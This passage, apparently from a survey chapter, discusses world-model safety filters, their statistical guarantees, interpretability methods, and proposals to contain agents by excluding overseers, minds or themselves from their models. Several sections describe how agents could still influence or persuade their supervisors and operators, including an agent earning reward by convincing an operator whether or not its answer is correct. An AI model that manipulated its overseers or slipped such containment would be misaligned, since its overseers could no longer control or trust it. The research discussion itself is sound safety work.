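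The researchers also compared filters in 480 runs on a physical arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best earlier filter. In a simulated task, the filter based on disagreement had fewer failures under some conditions, but it often made the arm stall.

The method responds only after an error occurs. On the delivery robot's wet tiles, it could detect that the robot was sliding and become more cautious, but it couldn't keep the robot off them in advance. It also measures error between two latent states, so if the encoder drops a hazard from both, the method misses it unless the hazard changes something else that the encoder keeps.

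### Rules set at run time

An operator can change a rule over written variables in seconds, for example by moving the centre of a circular no-go area. A latent filter normally needs a new classifier and a new safety value for each rule. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the operator supply an image of the situation to avoid. The filter encodes the image and keeps the robot away from latent states that are too similar to it. During training, any image in the recorded data could serve as the forbidden one, so a single filter learned to handle many rules.

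Similarity between raw latent states was a poor guide to whether a state was safe. In a simulated driving task, a filter that relied on it marked 48% of unsafe states as safe. The researchers therefore trained a small extra network to map latent states to a space where distance matches the rule's intended meaning, which cut the share of unsafe states the filter missed to 8%. In tests on a physical arm that swept sweets across a table, the filter kept the sweets out of whichever area the picture indicated, with violations in under 2% of recorded states.

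The extra network learned from labels that gave the position of the car or of the objects on the table, so people had already chosen position as the variable that mattered. The picture only supplied its value. A photograph of a broken cup would not teach this filter to avoid breaking things. Agrawal and colleagues also note that they tested only pictures from the world model's training data.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

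Most of these filters rely on conformal calibration, which provides a weaker guarantee than readers may assume. For the rice and the maze, it limits the chance that the filter accepts an action, given that the action is hazardous. If that limit is 2% and the controller proposes 50 independent hazardous actions, the robot can still have a 64% chance of carrying out at least one, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

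The limit is also an average over all kinds of hazard, so an engineer who checks only the overall rate can pass a filter that does poorly on one kind. In the maze, the filter on the ordinary world model couldn't detect the block and accepted 15% of the hazards the block caused. It accepted only about 2% of hazards overall because it dealt well with the walls, which were far more predictable.

Seo and colleagues instead use calibration to ensure that familiar situations rarely set off the alarm meant for unfamiliar ones. This doesn't guarantee that the alarm will go off when a situation is unfamiliar.

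All of these limits depend on future cases resembling the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, while a planner searches for actions with high scores. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter itself can make future cases differ by steering the robot into recoveries that the calibration data lacks. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), on robots that interact with others, gives a similar warning and suggests switching to a more conservative filter when the robot's estimates become unreliable.

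Adaptive conformal inference avoids the assumption by adjusting the threshold after every step. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) proves that, in the long run, the filter's lower bound on the next safety value will be wrong in at most a chosen share of steps. The paper calls this a soft guarantee. It concerns the learned safety value, not accidents, and it allows errors to cluster when they are most dangerous. In Cao and Bansal's test, the error signal that this filter uses stayed at zero for several steps after the car hit the slippery patch, because the safety value came from the same mistaken model.

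Other researchers calibrate more of the system. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) builds calibrated safety classifiers into the planner, so that it searches for plans that satisfy the constraint instead of relying on a filter to correct them. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tests the complete controller, including its filter and backup policy, on a sample of starting conditions. If k of N runs fail, the probability that a new run will be safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. After 100 runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that at least 97% of runs from similar starting conditions will be safe. This test covers the combined errors of all the parts, but it gives a statistical result, not a formal proof. The test also requires a way to recognise failure without using the latent state, such as the infrared camera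 that measured the wax.

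## Reading what a world model represents

Kim and colleagues had to run tests to find out that their camera-only model lacked the wax's temperature, because a latent state has no variable names to look up. With a written model, an engineer could have searched its list of variables for *temperature*. But researchers with suitable tools can read a good deal from a learned network, and a model whose variables all have names can still mislead its readers, so the usual argument that named variables are readable and learned ones are not is only partly right.

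### Probing a network that plays Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flipping each other's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer, to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They wanted to know whether its activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction, encoded the board.

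They trained probes, simple classifiers like the one Kim and colleagues used on the wax images, to read the contents of each square from the frozen network's activations. For one square, a linear probe computes a score for each possible content k (black, white or empty),

score_k = w_k · z + b_k

where z is the list of 512 activations, and picks the highest. The linear probes misread more than 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer misread fewer than 2%, compared with about 26% when the researchers applied them to an untrained copy of the network.

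The comparison with an untrained copy matters because the list of moves determines the board. A powerful enough probe could compute the board from any activations that preserve the moves, and the result would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's.

The linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the discs "black" and "white". Neel Nanda and colleagues later labelled them "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes could then read the board well. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, so no weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" can express whether a disc is black. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite this sensitivity to the choice of description as a weakness of probes.

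If a probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that the probe can extract, though the network may not use it. When a probe fails, the information may be absent, or the network may store it in variables other than the ones the researchers named. Probes also can't find variables that nobody has labeled.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a variable by changing it and watching the output. Li and colleagues picked a square, adjusted Othello-GPT's activations until the probe read a different disc there, and then ran the remaining layers. If the network relies on its internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of wrong moves fell from about 2.7 without the edit to about 0.1 with it. Edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have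 been recalling games from its training data.

An engineer could run the same test on the delivery robot by editing the latent state until a probe reads "person ahead", then checking whether the model predicts more collisions. If the forecast doesn't change, the dynamics may not use that variable, and a safety filter that relies on those dynamics would miss the person.

A successful intervention shows that the variable affects the measured output, though the variable may not affect other outputs. The edited activations may also be unlike any that the network produces by itself, so its response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works. A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the network might rely on a second copy of the information.

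### Decoding an imagined state

Some world models, such as Dreamer, have a decoder that turns each state of an imagined rollout into an image, so an engineer can watch a plan before the robot carries it out. For a model without a decoder, such as MuZero, an engineer can train one on the frozen latent states.

Decoded images are easy to read, but viewers can trust them too much because a decoder has to fill in every pixel, even when the latent state lacks the information. Suppose the state doesn't include whether a floor is wet, and 20% of the recorded floors were wet. A decoder that minimises squared error will average the possibilities and produce a floor with a fifth of a wet floor's shine. A decoder that generates sharp images will produce a floor that is clearly wet or clearly dry, and a viewer can't tell whether that detail came from the world model's prediction or was filled in by the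 decoder. Generating many images from the same state helps, because details that the state doesn't determine should vary between them.

A decoder can also omit information that the state does contain, if it covers too few pixels to matter in training.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and interventions require researchers to name a variable in advance. Sparse autoencoders look for variables without labels. They approximate each vector of activations x as a sum of directions from a long learned list:

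x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a direction, b is a constant vector, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. The list usually has many more directions than x has numbers. Training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the f values, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction and try to name it.

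An autoencoder can find variables that nobody had thought of. But a direction that activates on pictures of wet floors might track reflections instead, so the label "wet floor" is a hypothesis that needs an intervention to test. The autoencoder's reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A rare hazard could easily be in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

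### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the units in a network's hidden layers, seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) said that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

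Several researchers challenged this view in late 2026. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to mix jobs have one job that spread to neighbouring ideas during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages are rough and depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

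In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

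*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether written descriptions of neurons are accurate. The researchers gave a second model a neuron's description and asked it whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's calculations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder directions.

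A model can have too many neurons for a person to read, even if each one is readable. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations at each step, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons to stay within the limit, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token (a word or part of one), and the largest about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would take 79 hours to review what the largest model used for a single token.

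These results matter most for language-model agents, which have no separate state variables to inspect, but they may not carry over to a planner's latent state. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little packing in the neurons but does expect it in the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to. A latent state is more like that vector, because it must hold everything the model will need later in a limited set of numbers.

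Labels still have an advantage for enforcing a rule. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An agent's behaviour can reveal what it has learned even if nobody can see inside it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals can recover the environment's dynamics from its choices. They assume that:

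- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and always observes the current state;
- the agent accepts goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between sequences;
- for every such goal, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent;
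- its choices are not random.

The procedure offers the agent bets. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a drive drains the delivery robot's battery from level three to level two, and the true answer is 25%. The robot's goal is to make the drive 100 times, returning to the same starting state each time, and to win one of two bets. It bets that the battery will drop at most r times if its first action is *a*, or more than r times if its first action is *b*.

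The engineer poses this goal with r = 0, then r = 1, and so on. An ideal agent chooses *b* while r is small and switches to *a* at r = 25, where "at most r" becomes the more likely outcome. Dividing 25 by 100 gives the probability. Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces the whole table of dynamics. The engineer needs only the first action each time, so the robot never has to make the drives.

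An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the error in the estimated probability P is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With n = 100, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.25, the estimate is within 0.065 of the true value. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. An agent that optimizes only for the next step needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from its choices.

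Rare events are the weak point for safety. If an accident happens once in 1,000 attempts, the same formula allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the accident's probability. A robot could meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned that the accident is possible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The guarantee didn't apply to these agents because they failed completely at some goals. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

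*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions and to environments that the agent can't fully observe, provided that δ is below one half. The goals must still refer to the true states, because an agent can be optimal for goals that refer only to observations without knowing the underlying world. For example, if every state looks the same, the agent has nothing to learn.

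Because of this condition, the procedure recovers probabilities only over states that the person posing the goals has already named. If the engineer's list has no variable for wetness, no bet will involve it, and the procedure won't reveal what the robot knows about wet floors. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes the dynamics, not that the agent uses them to plan.

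### Networks that predict well without the expected model

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

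Their general test, the inductive-bias probe, examines how a network extends a small amount of new data. For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network briefly on a few move lists with the labels of the boards they lead to.
3. Record its answers for other move lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels.

A network that represents boards should give the same answer to two move lists that lead to the same board, whatever the labels are. Across many rounds, it should often give different answers for different boards. The table shows both scores for three of the five network types tested, with 1 as the best possible score.

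| Network | Earlier training on Othello moves | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | No | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba | Yes | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Simple recurrent network | No | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Simple recurrent network | Yes | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Learning to predict moves made every type of network more likely to treat different boards as the same, and many of these boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong board, but one with exactly the right legal moves. The networks had kept the information their training task needed, much as a value-equivalent model keeps only what affects the value.

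Vafa and colleagues' results don't contradict the theorem, because their networks had learned to predict sequences, while Richens and colleagues assume an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long goals. The two groups also use "world model" differently. Richens and colleagues mean a table of probabilities that someone can recover from the agent, while Vafa and colleagues mean a set of states that shapes how the network learns new tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still surprisingly ambiguous.

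They also don't contradict the experiments on Othello-GPT, which showed that a network can use an internal representation of the board to choose legal moves. But a designer who wants to attach a new rule to a learned model needs more than evidence that the network uses a variable for its original task. The rule "stop if a person is ahead" is a new task for the network. Even if a probe reads "person" accurately on familiar images, a classifier trained on a few violations may not use that variable to generalise to new cases.

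### Concept bottlenecks

Instead of searching for named variables after training, a designer can force the network to use them. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One network, g, turns the input x into a list of named concepts c, such as "ball: height 40". A predictor, f, computes the output y from c alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

People label the concepts in the training data, and g learns to predict those labels. People can then read c, correct a wrong entry and see how the output changes.

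In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built game-playing agents with a series of bottlenecks. The agent receives a list of objects with properties such as position and size. Written formulas turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from the relations, and software converts the network into a decision tree that a person can follow. On nine Atari games, these agents did about as well as ordinary deep networks or better, with some guidance from people about which concepts to use and what to reward.

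### A Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues read their agent's decision tree and found that it chose its moves by comparing its own paddle's height with the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle is a more reliable signal.

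To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of their agent and of ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Nobody had noticed this strategy before, though the game is one of the most studied in the field. Importance maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's choice, had marked both paddles and the ball, so the deep networks seemed to be playing sensibly.

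Named variables also made the fault easy to repair. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which then played well with or without a visible opponent.

The case shows the value of readable variables under good conditions, since the object list came from the game's memory, not from a camera. When the researchers added noise and hid 5% of the objects, neural versions of the agents still learned well on every game except *Kangaroo*. But the method cannot yet describe a maze, which an agent needs to do in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

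### When a named variable carries extra information

A learned bottleneck can pass information that its variable names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the delivery robot's bottleneck has a variable *person-ahead*, a number from 0 to 1, and no variable for wetness. Because training rewards accurate predictions of slips, the network could learn to output 0.02 for an empty, dry corridor and 0.08 for an empty, wet one, and the predictor could learn to use the difference to predict slips. A reviewer would read 0.08 as an 8% chance of a person ahead when it indicates a wet floor.

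A true-or-false variable can carry at most one bit of information, while a number from 0 to 1 with two decimal places can carry up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network to score images on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then used a classifier to predict from those two scores alone whether other digits were odd or even. None of these digits was a 4 or a 5, so the correct concept labels were the same for all of them, and the classifier should have been right about half the time. It did clearly better, because the exact scores depended on the shape of each digit. The concept network hadn't been trained to help with the odd-even task, so leakage can occur even when the network and the classifier are trained separately.

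Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 prevents most leakage, but it also discards the model's uncertainty about whether a person is there. An engineer can test for leakage by changing a concept's value directly. If changing *person-ahead* from 0.08 to 0.02 alters the predicted chance of a slip in an empty corridor, the variable encodes something besides whether a person is there.

Little leakage of this kind was possible in Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agent, because its positions came from the game's memory and its relations from written formulas. The opponent's height was labelled accurately, and it was misleading only because the agent used it as a substitute for the ball.

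### How a written model becomes unreadable

Size is the simplest reason a world model with a readable vocabulary can still be hard to understand. Three moving objects in Pong have three distances between them, but 30 objects have 435. A decision tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 endings. Delfosse and colleagues note that too many irrelevant concepts make the tree hard to inspect, which is one reason they let people remove some. Cyc's 25 million rules and assertions are all in readable logic, but reading them at ten seconds each would take about 35 years of full-time work. People can still search such a model for a particular variable, but they can't easily see how millions of rules will interact.

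A name can also suggest more than the rules implement. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving their procedures names like UNDERSTAND, and suggested using names like G0034 until the programmers had shown that the procedures deserved the original names. Someone who replaces *safe-to-pass* in a world model with G0034, and reads only the rules that set and use it, may find that it means "no obstacle within one metre". Reviewers have particular reason to check the names in code world models written by language models, which easily produce plausible names.

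Finally, a variable's meaning can drift while its name and rules stay the same, as with the delivery robot's worn battery and the bucket on its tray. An engineer reading the model's code would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the labelling function or in the world. Finding it requires comparing the variable with what it is supposed to describe. If *carrying* is wrong 5% of the time, 60 random spot checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

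## Limiting an agent by what it cannot model

An engineer who can read a model's list of variables can also leave some off it deliberately. If a planner has no variable for its overseers, its own hardware or anyone's state of mind, it seems unable to plan to influence them. This containment argument needs five premises:

1. The agent chooses every action by comparing the futures that its world model predicts.
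2. The model predicts only the variables in its vocabulary.
3. The vocabulary has no variable for the excluded thing.
4. No combination of the other variables does the same job.
5. The vocabulary never grows.

If all five premises hold, the agent never selects an action because of its effect on the excluded thing. One premise, that a model predicts only its own variables, is true by definition, but the other four can fail. For example, if the model's latent state is learned, an engineer has no list of variables to check for the excluded thing.

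Many agents also don't choose every action by prediction, and leaving out a variable only limits the actions they do choose that way. Suppose a supervisor scores the delivery robot's work and gives higher scores after receiving parcels early. A robot that learns from those scores by trial and error will come to serve the supervisor first, even without a variable for the supervisor's mood. In a 2019 discussion of his own containment proposal, Byrnes distinguished this kind of learning, which even bacteria manage through evolution, from choosing an action with foresight.

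### A robot that moves people without modelling them

The delivery robot could have a fourth variable, *blocked*, which is true when something is in its way, and an action that sounds a chime. Nothing in this vocabulary represents a person, but most obstacles in the corridor are people, who take 20 seconds to move on if the robot waits and 2 seconds if it chimes. A robot that learns its dynamics by counting will learn this difference, and its planner will chime at every obstacle. The robot will then move people out of its way far more often than random actions would, so it fails the test for containment.

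The missing variable does prevent the robot from planning slower kinds of influence. Suppose people avoid the corridor after a morning of heavy chiming, and the robot then finds it blocked on 10% of afternoon trips instead of 30%. If the robot chimes heavily on half of all mornings, it will estimate a 20% chance of a blockage every afternoon, because no variable records what happened in the morning. The planner therefore calculates no benefit from chiming early.

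This protection holds only if none of the listed variables happens to record earlier chiming. If chiming drained the battery, a low charge in the afternoon would correlate with an empty corridor. A model that lets *blocked* depend on battery level would learn that correlation, and the planner could use it. A recurrent latent state like Dreamer's offers even less protection, because it can retain information about the morning whenever that improves its predictions.

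### Causing an effect without aiming at it

Even a sound containment argument would show only that an agent doesn't aim at an effect. The agent can still cause the effect, as the delivery robot does when it leaves muddy tracks that its model doesn't represent.

Leaving people out of a program's model can even cause the program to influence them. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021) describes a program that learns to predict share prices while people secretly watch its forecasts. When it predicts a rise that doesn't come, they decide the share is cheap and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. The program is therefore wrong about falls more often than about rises, and training gradually stops it from predicting falls. Its forecasts become self-fulfilling, although it has no variable for the people reading them. One of Byrnes's remedies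 is to give the program data on what its readers saw, which is the opposite of excluding them from its model.

An agent that can't model people also can't foresee harm to them. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model used to veto dangerous actions has to cover people's social and mental lives, because actions can have unforeseen consequences there as much as in the physical world. A robot that represents both a person and a trolley only as *blocked* has no reason to pass the person more slowly. Its designer could help it avoid collisions by adding people's positions and speeds but not their beliefs and wishes, or by treating people as obstacles that might move anywhere, but the robot still couldn't foresee that someone will be frightened.

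### The basement and the number 333

Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* names this kind of deliberate ignorance. An AI has an epistemic exclusion if it doesn't model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only in a restricted way that reduces accuracy. The entry uses two examples to explain why this is hard to achieve.

In one thought experiment, an AI predicts everything in the world extremely well except the contents of your basement. Since most facts are connected to many others, it would probably build something that isn't officially a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. In another, a brilliant mathematician must never know whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to avoid noticing that the digits add up to 9, which makes the number divisible by 3, and would struggle if asked to calculate 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), which equals 333.

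Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents makes the basement example precise. Suppose the basement sometimes floods, and either the pump's electricity use or damp on the ground floor is enough to reveal it. Any model that fully accounts for the connection between the two must then contain enough information to determine whether the basement is flooded, whatever its variables are called. This is encouraging for translating human concepts into a learned model, but it also means those concepts are hard to keep out. The theorem doesn't cover a fact that leaves only one trace, such as what someone wrote in a notebook in the basement, though a model may still learn it.

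Arbital replies that an exclusion doesn't have to be perfect. Designers would have a practical reason for it, and some level of partial ignorance would be enough. They could also give up some accuracy elsewhere, for example by having the agent forecast the electricity and the damp separately and ignore the link between them.

The theorem suggests that it is hopeless to keep people out of an agent's world model entirely, but not to keep out finer details about them. People leave traces almost everywhere, so an accurate model of a city will represent them somehow. A person's private fears, however, often can't be worked out from any single source, and that sort of detail matters most for manipulation.

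### Machines that cannot model minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* applies epistemic exclusion to minds. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie may model minds only with an approved class of simple models. The restriction is meant to stop it from manipulating its programmers and from simulating people in so much detail that the simulations might suffer. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

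The entry sketches two designs. The first would detect when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about a mind, and hand it to an approved model. This needs a test that recognises every such case, including predictions about things that people have partly affected, such as almost everything in an office building. The second would use only algorithms that its makers understand, and people would have to approve each new subject before the system could model it. If the system proposed one new subject per second, they would have 86,400 decisions to make a day. Arbital warns that this design takes a great deal of vigilance.

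A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would give up so much ability for safety, since that would take remarkable coordination. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that stays under control until it starts thinking about people, and argues that such an AI would have a deep flaw that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

Kim and colleagues' simulated vehicle supports the worry about a deeper fault. Its safety filter kept the vehicle on the hot plate, where the camera would never show the damage, although nothing in the system modelled an observer. That worry is a weaker objection if exclusion is only one safeguard among several, because an AI with an undiscovered fault is less dangerous if it is bad at persuading people. Arbital's entry calls the restriction very severe and says that most of the other problems of controlling such an AI would still need solving.

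In STEM AI, a proposal the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in 2020, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it never reasons about anything else. This partly answers the complaint about usefulness, since advances in a field like protein folding would be valuable without any understanding of people.

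Hubinger sees two weaknesses. A system that models only its own subject could still create another that models everything. STEM AI also couldn't help with research on aligning AI with human wishes, because its safety depends on not modeling humans, so it might speed up dangerous technology without making that technology easier to control.

Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes similar limits for individual products. A drug-discovery assistant, for example, would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it should be poor at modelling human psychology and at the computer engineering needed to copy itself. Mateusz acknowledges that the useful abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones in some fields, such as psychotherapy, where a system that couldn't model a patient's mind would be useless.

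### An oracle with no concept of itself

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposed excluding only the system itself from the world model of an oracle, an AI that does nothing but answer questions. The oracle would learn by predicting hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as the internet, and its world model would give no special status to the computer running it. It might learn from the news that an AI project runs on a supercomputer in Mexico without connecting that project to itself.

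People would phrase their questions to it as requests for predictions. To look for a cancer treatment, they would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, and then test the treatment described in that scenario themselves.

Byrnes reasoned that a program can influence the world on purpose only if it represents both its own operations, such as writing a 0 to a certain register, and their effects, such as a programmer reading the register and reacting. Information about those reactions is very hard to keep out of the data. Byrnes therefore wanted to keep the program's own operations out of the model, by strictly separating the variables that describe the world from those that describe the program's processing.

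Commenters questioned whether anyone could build a system without a self-model. A system predicts better if it knows that it affects the world, so training might produce a self-model even if the designers didn't intend one. Byrnes conceded that one of his examples was wrong, because a simple search procedure with no concept of itself can still select a predictive program that has one. He soon replaced the proposal with a broader one in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note that he was no longer excited about that direction either.

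By 2021 Byrnes thought that self-awareness had been the wrong thing to exclude. He now wanted a program in which no step of the computation happens because of its expected effects outside the program. A predictor could meet this condition even if it observed its own activations and tried to predict them like any other data. Ordinary training on existing text helps, because the right answer is already fixed when the program makes its guess, so the program gains nothing by changing the world to match its guess.

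Byrnes acknowledged that this barrier isn't perfect either. Some people who suspect that our universe is a simulation try to influence whoever runs it, though they have only ever seen the universe from the inside. A program might do the same. He had also come to expect that general AI would need reinforcement learning, with the predictor as one part of a planning agent. Making that part safe would then be only "an infinitesimal step" towards a safe agent. A planner has to represent its own actions, because its model must predict what each of them leads to.

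### An agent with no use for the outside world

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent whose incentives are arranged so that it gains nothing by influencing the outside world. The design does not try to hide that world from the agent. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.

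The agent maximises only the reward from the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. Any effect it has on the outside world therefore comes too late to change that reward. A sufficiently advanced agent would still infer that the outside world exists.

The incentive works only if the agent's model gets the timing right. Suppose the model predicts the reward stored in the computer's memory, when it should predict the reward the operator gives. The two rewards are identical as long as nobody alters the memory, so the agent can't learn from experience which model is correct. But an agent with the wrong model could see a benefit in outside events that might change the stored reward.

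Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory. Each candidate model may use ℓ cells of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Before any evidence arrives, its weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. An accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and bring it up to date afterwards, which saves memory. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track them as they happen.

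They call a model benign if, roughly, nothing that the agent causes outside during an episode can affect that episode's rewards. They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1, assuming that:

- the true environment is among the candidate models;
- any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one;
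- no information leaves the room while the door is shut;
- nobody has tampered with the computer.

The evidence for the memory assumption is modest. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those designed for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also applies only in the long run. The agent would need far too much computing power to build, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

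The design avoids the basement problem because the accurate model is also the safe one, so the agent has no need for a substitute. But the model still contains a human mind, and the agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because operators can discover a bad answer and try again. That may be too optimistic if the answer causes harm the first time someone acts on it, even though the agent never aimed to cause it.

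### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers of language models have begun to keep some subjects out of their models by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered some of the training sets to remove documents about areas of biology that could help someone cause harm.

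The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% in a final, more specialised one. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the final set that the keyword list alone would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

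To measure the models' knowledge, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, where chance is 25%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

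A model can also have knowledge that its outputs don't show. To check for this, the researchers further trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens about the excluded subject. The models still had far less knowledge of it than a model trained on unfiltered text, so most of the knowledge was probably missing and not just suppressed.

The most important result for containment is that the filtered models could answer 1,000 new questions well when the researchers supplied passages containing the answers. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to understand them, so the models could still represent the excluded subject once someone described it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this in models that stay on a company's own servers, where the company could supply the missing knowledge only to people it trusts.

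Removing one area of biology meant discarding about a twelfth of the documents. Excluding information about people would be much harder, because nearly every document on the internet contains something about what people want or believe, and scientific papers are full of arguments meant to convince a reader.

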